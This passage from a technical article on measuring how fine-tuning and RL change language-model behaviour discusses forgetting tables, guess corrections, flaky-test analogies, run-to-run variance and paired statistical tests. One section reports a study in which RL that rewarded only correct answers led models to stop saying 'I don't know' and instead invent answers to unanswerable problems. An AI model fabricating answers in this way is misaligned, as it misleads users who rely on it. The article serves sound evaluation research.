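| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B–32B | 6.7–8.5% | 8.2–11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
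| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, 7B–32B | 3.9–7.7% | 6.2–9.1% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Nemotron code reasoning, 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |

In the Llama row, after the correction, the share of answers the model knew went from 54.5% to 55.1%. The model lost about a tenth of the items and gained slightly more, which an average would have hidden.

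Further pretraining in one field caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Instruction tuning caused similar losses but larger gains, especially in mathematics, and larger models usually forgot less. Reasoning training from a base model brought the largest gains. QwQ-32B, for example, gained 54.8 points on mathematics problems that require a written answer. When reasoning training began from an instruction-tuned model, a small dataset changed little outside mathematics. Results with large datasets varied widely, though training on a mixture of subjects seemed to cause less forgetting than training only on code or mathematics. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the earlier and later models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

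The losses were often largest in the Culture category, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% during instruction tuning. This category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about movie recommendations, so these losses are weak evidence of a general loss of cultural knowledge.

Reading the new failures changed the interpretation of some of the worst results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included RL, often ignored the prompt's instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Code models put answers inside programs, or replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. Using a language model to extract the answers made the Qwen result less extreme but left the overall trends unchanged. The models did fail to follow instructions, but these failures don't show that they lost the knowledge the questions were testing.

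Some of the gains are also open to doubt. Part of the improvement on MMLU may come from the prompt, because the base models answered without reasoning first, while the later models reasoned step by step. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to better instruction following.

### Why the study doesn't isolate reinforcement learning

Harmon and colleagues group RL with supervised training on reasoning examples because both produced similar amounts of forgetting and backward transfer. In an appendix, they separate the models by method and again find no systematic difference. They suggest that the range of the training data matters more than the method.

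This is weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because the models in the two groups also differ in starting checkpoint, size, subject matter and amount of data, any of which could hide a difference between the methods. *Retaining by Doing* compares the methods more directly, training Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. It finds that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, with equal or better performance on the task being trained.

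The choice of earlier model is another obstacle. Harmon and colleagues compare QwQ-32B with the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, so the 5.4% figure for QwQ-32B includes the effects of everything its developers did between the two. The highest forgetting in the study, 28.8% for a mathematics model called OpenMath2, is listed under training from instruction-tuned models, but the starting scores in its table are identical to those of the base Llama 3.1 8B. The 28.8% therefore also seems to include the change from base model to fine-tuned model.

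INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL, comes closer to a test of RL alone. It showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Harmon and colleagues suspect that RL hardly changed this model, since it improved little even at the mathematics it was trained for. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of successful RL.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can pass an item by luck and later fail it without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens from accuracy before training (a₀), accuracy after training (a₁) and the number of options (k).

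They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among all k options. On average, one guess in k is right and the other k − 1 are wrong, so there is one lucky pass for every k − 1 failures. The share of items that the earlier model passed by luck is therefore

(1 − a₀) / (k − 1)

A lucky pass becomes a new failure only if the later model gets the item wrong. They treat the two events as independent and multiply by the later failure rate:

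new failures from guessing = (1 − a₀) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

They subtract this from the observed new-failure rate and replace any negative result with zero. The same quantity serves as the correction for fixes.

Harmon and colleagues' worked example is a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Lucky passes before training make up 20% / 3 = 6.7% of the items, and 30% of these is 2%, so raw forgetting of 10% should become 8% after correction. But they give "about 6%", both in the first version of the paper, from October 2025, and in the current version, published at ICLR 2026. This looks like a slip in the example and doesn't by itself cast doubt on the results in their tables.

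The example also assumes that training fixed nothing. A 10-point fall in accuracy means that training broke at least 10% of the items. If it also fixed 5%, it must have broken 15%.

A more serious problem is that the formula can report forgetting in a model that hasn't changed. Suppose a model always answers 60% of the questions on a four-option test correctly and picks at random on the rest. A quarter of the random picks are right, so it scores 70%. If we run the test again with new random picks, each randomly answered question has a ¼ × ¾ chance of going from right to wrong. That makes 7.5% of all questions look like new failures, but the formula subtracts only 10% × 30% = 3%. It counts the remaining 4.5% as forgetting.

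The correction is too small because it applies the overall failure rate of 30% to the lucky passes. The model is still guessing on those items, so it will fail 75% of them.

Non-uniform guessing can make this worse. If the model can rule out two of the four options, it gets half its guesses right and scores 80%. On a second run with fresh guesses, 10% of the items look like new failures, but the formula subtracts only 1.3%.

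If the guesses aren't independent, the error can go the other way. The later model was trained from the earlier one and may well repeat its guesses, for instance by favoring option B when unsure. If it repeated every guess, guessing would produce no new failures, and the formula would subtract real forgetting. Results for INTELLECT-2 suggest that models repeat some of their guesses. After the correction, it still knew about 79% of the answers. Fresh uniform guesses on the rest would leave about 3% apparent forgetting on a four-option test, but the reported figure was 1.3%.

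Real forgetting also goes uncounted when a model correctly guesses an answer it has forgotten, which should happen a quarter of the time with four options. The errors may partly cancel, but the two accuracies alone are not enough to determine by how much. Figures of 4% or 5% in the table above could be largely due to guessing.

Harmon and colleagues compared the correction with a stricter count, which keeps only items on which two runs agree both before and after training. The two measures were highly correlated across the smaller tests, and the overall trends were the same. This supports their comparisons between types of training more than the exact percentages. Running one unchanged model twice measures the effect of chance without assumptions about how models guess.

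### Defining a pass by the failure of interest

Most of the comparisons above count a correct answer as a pass. That works when the failure of interest is a wrong answer, but it can miss other failures. As with the refusals discussed earlier, if the base model says "I don't know" and the fine-tuned model invents an answer, the item is 0→0 when graded for correctness but 1→0 when graded for whether the model invents answers. An evaluator should therefore count an item as passed when the model avoids the failure being studied.

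Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied this kind of failure by training four open models with RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem in the standard training set had an answer. They rewarded only correct answers, so replying "I don't know" never earned more than a wrong guess.

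Shi and colleagues then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer. One set contained 600 word problems, and another contained 1,032 factual questions. They made the third set themselves by altering competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and checked all 246 of the resulting problems by hand.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" on 30% of the 600 word problems before RL and 8% after it. The rate fell for all four models on all three sets. After RL, the other three models gave this answer on at most 1% of the word problems. Ordinary mathematics scores would not have revealed the drop, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 90% of GSM8K and 72% of MATH-500 after the same training.

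Measured by failure rate, however, most of the problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was there before RL. The model answered 70% of the unanswerable word problems before RL and 92% after it, so RL added 22 percentage points, or 24% (22/92) of the later rate. The same probably holds for the other models, because Shi and colleagues report that all four began with average refusal rates between 0 and 20%.

The rates also limit the possible number of new failures. The model refused about 180 of the 600 problems before RL and about 48 after it, so between 132 and 180 problems went from pass to fail. The paper doesn't report the individual outcomes needed to narrow this range.

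The grading may overstate the failure rate before RL. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put the words "I don't know" in a box, so a model that explained in ordinary prose that a fact was missing would count as having failed. If the models often did this before RL, the comparison understates how much of the failure RL caused.

Shi and colleagues also trained models with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its GSM8K score was 85% instead of 90%. One small mathematics model refused only 4%. For the models that did learn to refuse, the result suggests that the loss of refusals depends on the problems and rewards used in RL and isn't inevitable.

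Other behavior can change in the same unnoticed way. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separately tests what a model can do, how it behaves by default and whether it follows required formats. The study found marked changes in default behavior and robustness as well as knowledge. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative changes, while preference training caused smaller ones and sometimes restored part of what a model had lost. An evaluator can often score the same responses under several criteria and make a separate four-outcome table for each.

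When outputs are scored on a scale, the evaluator also has to decide how large a drop counts as a failure. Echterhoff and colleagues scored conversation summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary and counted any decrease as a negative flip. By this standard, 49% of the summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2, although the average score rose from 32.1 to 32.3. Many of these decreases may be too small for a reader to notice. Setting a minimum acceptable score before seeing the results gives a more useful count.

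## Rerunning items to separate real changes from chance

A model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a new failure (1→0) in the four-outcome table may be due to chance alone. Software engineers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same version of the code, and they usually rerun them. Rerunning items also helps with language models, but an evaluator has to use the extra runs differently.

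### Flaky tests

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree. Only about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, yet about 84% of the switches from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Most code changes break nothing, so chance failures can outnumber real ones even when they are rare.

Google's testing system reran tests that developers had labeled flaky and counted a test as passed if at least one run passed (Ziftci and Cavalcanti, *De-Flake Your Tests*). Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran the test suites of open-source Java projects 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests (*Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*). Some failed about half the time and others only once in 4,000 runs. Five reruns or fewer were enough to recognize a flaky failure at least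 82% of the time. The failure rate could also depend on whether a test ran alone or with others. One test failed 39.1% of the time when run alone but 10.9% of the time as part of its suite.

Another remedy is to quarantine flaky tests by moving them out of the set that can block a release. Micco warns that this can hide a real bug. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, found that flaky tests revealed more than a third of the regression faults in the Chromium browser. An evaluator who drops every item with unstable results could likewise discard many of the items on which RL made the model worse.

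A third approach is to recognize flaky failures by their symptoms. *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching* (An, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tested this on SAP HANA, a large commercial database. The researchers stored the error messages and call sequences of failures that reruns had shown to be flaky, after removing details such as network addresses. If a new failure matched a stored one often enough, they classified it as flaky without a rerun. These classifications were right at least 96% of the time and caught 76% of flaky failures, which would reduce the machine time spent on reruns by about 62%. An evaluator could do the same for tool timeouts and dropped connections, which leave recognizable errors, but a wrong answer from an unlucky sample usually doesn't.

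### Why one pass doesn't clear a model

A model's failure rate matters, so one good answer on a rerun doesn't rule out a problem. If a model gives dangerous medical advice 30% of the time, a good second answer doesn't help the person who received a bad first one. Software testing is different, because engineers rerun a failed test to find out whether the code is broken, and a single pass is often enough to decide.

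A model that fails an item with probability f fails k independent attempts in a row with probability fᵏ. Counting the item as passed if any attempt passes therefore makes failures look much rarer than they are:

| True failure rate | Recorded as failed, 1 attempt | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.0008% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |

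If an evaluator runs an item ten times and counts it as passed if any attempt passes, they would almost certainly record a pass both before and after RL, even if RL raised the failure rate from 2% to 30%. Counting the item as failed if any attempt fails overstates rare failures. With ten attempts, a model that fails 2% of the time on each attempt would fail the item 18% of the time.

Rerunning only the new failures is also misleading, because it gives the later model extra chances to pass only where it did badly. Some items whose failure rate really rose will pass on the rerun and no longer count as new failures, while items the later model passed by luck will still count as fixed by RL.

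Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) starts from the premise that all real tests are flaky to some extent, so engineers should ask how flaky a test is. The company used each test's recent results to estimate how often it fails on code that it can also pass. An evaluator can do the same for a model by keeping every attempt and estimating each item's failure rate before and after RL.

### Where the variation comes from

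The most obvious source of variation between runs is sampling. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. This removes the randomness from sampling, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs.

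The remaining differences come partly from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterward may change.

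*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, but it did not vary with 32-bit numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan et al., 2026) found that outputs also differed between BF16 and another 16-bit format on identical hardware. An evaluator should therefore run both checkpoints in the same number format.

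Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured the effect on individual items by running a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 3,380 questions. Restarting the server changed the text of 24.56% of the answers, but only 1.38% switched between right and wrong. When the same requests were sent in a different order, 1.72% switched. Long mathematical solutions changed most often, because a small difference has more chances to affect the rest of a long answer.

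Rane then switched to software that performs each request's arithmetic in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All the differences disappeared, though inference ran about 4% slower. The software is useful for checking whether a change in the serving setup affects the answers, but it doesn't measure a model's failure rate. If two answers are almost equally likely, a very slight change in the weights can reverse the greedy choice on every run. The evaluator would then see a repeatable new failure even though the model's failure rate under ordinary sampling had barely changed.

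Agents, which use tools over many steps, vary much more from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. One agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so about 37% of tasks had mixed results. For web agents, *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports that repeating a run under the same conditions changed the outcome of 12.1–14.3% of tasks in its main experiments. Websites, network delays and tool errors can add variation unrelated to the model.

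The last source of variation is the grader. When Rane graded 10,140 saved outputs a second time with the same programs, every result was the same. Language-model judges are less consistent. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), two judge models scored 259 responses from 1 to 5, and 19.0% of the variance remained after accounting for differences between the responses and for one judge being stricter overall. Collecting specific facts about each response and computing the score from them by rule lowered that share to 14.2%. An evaluator can measure grader variation separately by grading the same saved responses more than once.

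### How chance produces new failures

Suppose that both models pass an item 70% of the time, so RL changed nothing. If each model attempts it once, the chance that the earlier model passes and the later one fails is

0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

On 1,000 such items, the evaluator would see about 210 new failures, all of them false. There would also be about 210 false fixes, so the overall pass rate would barely change. The probability of a false new failure is highest, at 25%, for an item that both models pass half the time, and falls to 1% for an item they both pass 99% of the time.

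The later model fails about 300 of the 1,000 items, and the earlier model passed 210 of those, so 70% of the later model's failures look new. The mistake is to assume that the earlier model would reliably pass those 210 items. Reading the later model's failed responses won't reveal this mistake, because they are real failures.

If the evaluator tests the 210 items again, both models will pass about 70% of them. The apparent fall from 100% to 0% in the first comparison occurred only because the evaluator selected items that the earlier model happened to pass and the later model happened to fail. This is regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when repeated.

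Taking more samples per item reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A researcher might draw ten samples per item from each model and study the items that the earlier model passed at least nine times, to see whether RL damaged its strengths. If every item's true pass rate is 70% under both models, about 149 of the 1,000 items will qualify by chance. On those items, the earlier model will average 92% and the later model 70%, an apparent loss of 22 points.

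The remedy is to select items using one set of samples and estimate the change using another. The evaluator might use ten samples from each model to make a shortlist, then draw fresh samples from both models for every item on it. In this example, both models would average 70% on the 149 items in the fresh samples, and the loss would disappear. If a loss persists in the fresh samples, the way the items were chosen can't explain it. The final estimate should exclude the first set, because including it would bring back some of the bias.

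### Comparing a model with itself

A self-comparison measures how many outcomes change by chance alone. The evaluator runs one model twice on the same items, under the conditions of the main comparison, and counts new failures and fixes as if the second run came from a different model.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) reran the unchanged Qwen3-8B on 200 problems from MATH-500. With one greedy answer per problem, the model appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 problems and gain it on 6. In a separate test, outcomes changed on 16 problems when the server handled 64 requests at a time, but on only 4 when it handled them one by one, so batching was the main cause but not the only one. Drawing 128 samples per problem and counting a problem as solved if at least about half were correct reduced the false changes to one loss and no gains.

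The self-comparison provides a baseline for judging real training. On 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, an unchanged model typically lost 8 by chance over four checkpoints. Models fine-tuned on their own selected answers lost 88 with one method and 106 with another. The model that lost 106 also gained 5.6 points in average accuracy. Chance can't explain losses this large, although choosing problems of intermediate difficulty makes losses more common than they would be on an ordinary test.

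The result of a single self-comparison also varies by chance. Rane ran the same configuration three times, and the number of changed outcomes ranged from 25 to 62 depending on which two runs were compared. When the two runs that differed least served as the baseline, the third failed Rane's test for a harmful change even though the configuration was the same. Rane recommends at least three runs, some with the requests in a different order. Xu and colleagues needed more runs for a statistic based on rare successes. Its false-positive rate was zero in one self-comparison but averaged 5.8% over 110, and the estimate became stable only with about nine baseline runs.

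Subtracting the self-comparison's new failures from those in the main comparison can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the earlier model passes every item 70% of the time, and RL lowers the pass rate to 40% on half the items and raises it to 100% on the rest. Comparing the earlier model with itself gives 21% new failures. The main comparison gives 42% on the first half and none on the second, which also averages 21%, so the difference is zero even though RL changed the pass rate on every item.

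Running both models twice solves this. Let p and q be an item's pass rates before and after RL. Two runs of the earlier model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the later model with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two self-comparisons from the main comparison leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

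The average of this quantity over all items is zero only if no pass rate changed. In the example, churn is 42% between the two models, 42% between runs of the earlier model and 24% between runs of the later one. The two within-model figures average 33%, so the excess is 42 − 33 = 9 points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 change in each item's pass rate. This average measures how much pass rates changed overall, but identifying which items got worse takes more samples of each.

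### Testing each item

Suppose the earlier model passes an item on 9 of 10 attempts and the later model on 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models have the same pass rate. It takes the 12 passes and 8 failures as fixed and considers every way of dividing them between two groups of ten. The p-value here is about 0.02, which is reasonable evidence of a real change if the evaluator chose this item in advance.

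A difference in failure counts between the two models on one item is much weaker evidence of a real change if the item was picked because it stood out among 2,000. Testing that many items at the usual 5% level could produce up to 100 false alarms even if RL changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.000025. With ten samples per model, a difference meets this threshold only if one model fails all ten and the other fails none, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001. If the other model fails even once, the p-value rises to about 0.0001, which is above the threshold.

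Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, rather than the chance of any false alarm. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each item a threshold of 5% times its rank divided by the number of items. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flags that item and all those ranked before it.

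The threshold therefore depends on how many other items changed. Among 2,000 items, a split of 9 to 2 has a p-value of about 0.0055 and counts if at least 220 items have p-values that low. The original split of 9 to 3 would need about 791 items with p-values as low as its own. Bonferroni makes sense when a single false positive would be a serious problem, such as when citing one item as proof that RL caused a dangerous behavior. False discovery control is better for producing a list of items to investigate.

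Taking more samples helps far more than changing the correction. If the pass rates stay at 90% and 30% but each model makes 50 attempts, the p-value falls below one in a billion. Sampling all 2,000 items 50 times from both models takes 200,000 responses. Sampling every item ten times from both models, shortlisting 100 items, and then drawing 50 fresh samples per model for each of those takes 50,000. The evaluator then only has to correct for 100 tests in the second stage, though the shortlist will miss some real changes.

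Baseline samples can serve more than one comparison. Xu and colleagues combined 11 evaluations of their untrained model into 1,408 samples per problem and tested every trained model against those samples. As a check, they held out each evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model. The test found no changes in any of the 11.

Pooling means testing a group of items together. If RL lowers the pass rate from 90% to 80% on each of 100 items, ten samples per item will rarely reveal the drop on any one item. Across all 100, the evaluator has 1,000 samples from each model, and a 10-point drop is about six times its standard error. Pooling therefore works better for detecting a small, widespread change. It can't identify the affected items, and improvements on some can cancel losses on others, so the evaluator should define the group before seeing the results.

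The pooled result also applies only to those 100 items. Treating ten attempts at the same question as ten different questions can exaggerate the evidence that a change will carry over to other questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives an extreme case in which every rerun produces identical results. The reruns add no information, yet the evaluator can make the p-value as small as they like by adding more of them. The next section covers tests that account for repeated attempts at the same question.

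### The Reliable Change Index

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) used the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology, to find which items had really changed between two versions of a model. Psychologists use the index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. They divide the change by its standard error and call it reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Cacioli treated each benchmark item like a patient and each sampled answer like a repeated measurement.

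The study used 2,000 ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B, sampling each model ten times per question at a temperature of 0.7. These comparisons reflect every change between versions, so they don't isolate the effect of RL.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
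| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |

Cacioli also compared the two Llama models using one greedy answer per item. This comparison missed 179 (42%) of the 425 items that the index classified as reliably changed. A model's pass rate on an item can fall from 90% to 60% while its greedy answer stays correct. Greedy decoding also flagged 329 items as changed, 83 of which had no reliable change according to the index. The paper describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged items, but 25% is the share of flags that were false. The false flags make up about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items.

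These figures depend on the index being right about which items changed, and its standard error is too small for many of them. Cacioli used a single value for every item in a pair, which was 0.085 for Llama. For an item that both models pass half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten samples is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.22

The value of 0.085 is low because it averages over many items that the models always pass or always fail, which show no sampling variation. It is about right for an item with a pass rate near 4% or 96%. Cacioli's rule counts a shift of 2 passes in 10 as reliable, but an item whose true pass rate stays at 50% has about a 50% chance of shifting that much. Cacioli acknowledges using one standard error for all items, but reports finding even more change when using separate values by difficulty, and takes this as a sign that the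 method is conservative. The calculation above shows that the method is too lenient for items in the middle of the range.

Some of the 425 "reliable" changes are therefore probably chance, and the 42% figure may be too high, since greedy decoding was often right not to flag those items. The count is also uncertain. The full-benchmark percentages imply 426 changed Llama items, and excluding items that both versions always passed or always failed can't increase that number, but the paper gives 591 after excluding them.

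Cacioli compared the results with a permutation null, built by shuffling the version labels many times to see what counts would arise if the labels made no difference. For Qwen, 254 items deteriorated, below the shuffled counts' 95th percentile of 299, so Cacioli concludes that shuffling the labels could produce that many.

This doesn't mean that Qwen's losses were sampling noise. The reported thresholds match what one would expect if each shuffle swapped all ten samples of an item at once, which reverses the direction of a change but keeps its size. Qwen had 560 changed items, and giving each a random direction produces an average of 280 losses, with a 95th percentile of about 299. The check therefore tests whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance, and can't show whether the items changed at all. The same applies to Llama, whose threshold of 229 fits 426 changed items. The full-benchmark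 percentages imply 220 gains and 206 losses for Llama, both below the threshold. The paper reports that both exceeded it, but it used the larger counts.

The size of the changes is better evidence. Among the Qwen items classified as changed, the median shift was 9 passes in 10, which sampling alone would almost never produce. Many of the Qwen changes are therefore real. The median for Llama was 5 in 10, so its churn figure is less certain.

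### The same question with 50 samples

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) repeated this kind of study with a stronger method. It tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following, with 50 samples per question from each model. It counted a change on an item as reliable only if the change was significant under Fisher's test with false discovery control and was at least 20 percentage points.

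The permutation null pooled the 100 results for each item and randomly reassigned 50 to each model, which removed any real difference between the models but kept the sampling noise. At the 95th percentile, the shuffled data contained no reliable changes, whereas the real data showed them in 12–24% of items. Every comparison included both gains and losses. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 in mathematics but did reliably worse on 6% of the problems.

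Xu and Wu then picked one of the 50 samples at random for each model and item to see what an ordinary single-sample comparison would have shown. The totals cover three pairs of models, so each question appears three times:

| Result with 50 samples | All items | New failures with one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 202 | 87 |
| Reliably better | 255 | 8 |
| Practically unchanged | 1,868 | 26 |
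| Inconclusive | 375 | 54 |
| Total | 2,700 | 175 |

Only half of the apparent new failures were reliable losses, and 8 were on items that had reliably improved. Comparing single samples also missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses, or 57%. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models passed only some of the time, so reliable changes and chance flips would probably both be less common on an easier test.

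The 20-point minimum suits ordinary accuracy but is too high for a rare, serious failure. A harmful behavior that rises from 2% to 10% of responses would not count as a reliable change no matter how many samples the evaluator drew. Without that minimum, detecting such a rise on a single item with 80% probability takes roughly 160 samples from each model, and more if the evaluator corrects for testing many items.

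## Testing the difference over a whole evaluation

Detecting a change on a single item can take more than a hundred responses from each model, but one response per item can be enough to detect a change in the average failure rate over many items. This comparison can show whether the later model fails more often overall and by roughly how much.

### Why both models should get the same items

If each model gets its own random set of items, one may score lower only because its set was harder. Giving both models the same items removes this source of error, and the uncertainty calculation should account for the shared items.

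Suppose an evaluator gives the same 1,000 items to both models and collects one response per item. Both models pass 630 items and both fail 260. There are 70 new failures and 40 fixes, so accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. To find the uncertainty, we score each new failure −1, each fix +1 and every other item 0. The average is −0.03, and the variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

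(70 + 40)/1000 − 0.03² = 0.1091

The standard error measures how far the observed difference typically lands from the true one by chance:

√(0.1091 / 999) ≈ 0.01045, or about 1.05 percentage points

(The divisor is 999 because the average comes from the same data.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the loss is probably between 1 and 5 points.

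An evaluator who ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two separate scores, 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.4311. The standard error would then be about 2.1 points and the p-value about 0.15, so the same results would look like noise. The unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance, which measures how far the two models pass the same items:

variance of the difference = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

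Here the covariance is the share of items both models passed minus the share expected if their results were unrelated, 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.161. Subtracting twice the covariance from 0.4311 gives 0.1091 again. With separate sets, each model would need about 4,000 items to match the precision of 1,000 shared ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, because it improves precision without extra data. Readers can repeat this calculation only if they have the results for each item, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores. Chandrahas (2026), who describes *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, had access only to published averages for nine models and so had to use the weaker unpaired test.

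### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the items whose outcome changed, and checks whether new failures and fixes are equally likely. If RL left every item's failure rate unchanged, each changed outcome would be as likely to be a new failure as a fix. In the example, 70 of the 110 changed outcomes were new failures. Under that assumption, a split at least this uneven has a probability of about 0.006 (the exact two-sided p-value).

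Sampling noise therefore doesn't bias the test, although it makes a real imbalance harder to detect. NVIDIA's evaluation software includes a tool that pairs the results, sorts the changes into regressions and improvements, and runs this test.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* uses a one-sided version of the test that checks only for harm, which would halve the p-value here to about 0.003. An evaluator should choose this version before seeing the results, because choosing afterward would let them pick whichever direction looks significant.

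The exact test is also conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated that, with up to 100 pairs and a nominal 5% level, its false-alarm rate was never much above 3%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 of their scenarios. In one medical study with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the p-value was 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p. The choice matters little in our example, where mid-p gives about 0.004.

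### When failures and fixes cancel

If there had been 200 new failures and 200 fixes, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 1. That correctly indicates no evidence of a change in the average, even though 200 items went from pass to fail.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a real case from comparing models with compressed versions that are cheaper to run. On one set of 198 questions, compression turned 17.17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right, so accuracy did not change. Across 1,707 comparisons, median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they passed different items. Some of this churn may be due to chance.

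High churn doesn't establish harm either. *When LLMs get significantly worse* tested two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 items. One changed 9.0% of outcomes and lost 0.79 points of accuracy (p ≈ 0.00002), while the other changed 8.7% with almost no effect on accuracy. Rerunning the original model changed 1.3% of outcomes, and switching hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. The paper concludes that there is no principled null hypothesis for churn, since the amount expected by chance depends on the setup. But evaluators can measure that amount for their own setup with the self-comparison from the previous section.

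An evaluator needs a net test, such as McNemar's test or the paired standard error, to find out whether RL made the model fail more often overall. To see whether RL changed which items the model fails, they need to compare churn with the self-comparison rate. Such a change can matter for attribution even when the average stays the same.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains one particular set of questions, and another equally good set would give a different result. For a paired comparison with n items and K responses per item from each model, the two combine as

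(standard error)² = (D + P/K) / n

D is the variance across items of the true change in pass rate. P is the prediction variance, the average over items of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), where p and q are an item's pass rates before and after RL. Sampling more responses per item reduces only the noise from P, while adding more items reduces the noise from both D and P.

Wang estimates the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that solve about half of them:

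| Comparison | Standard error | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many responses | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many responses | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

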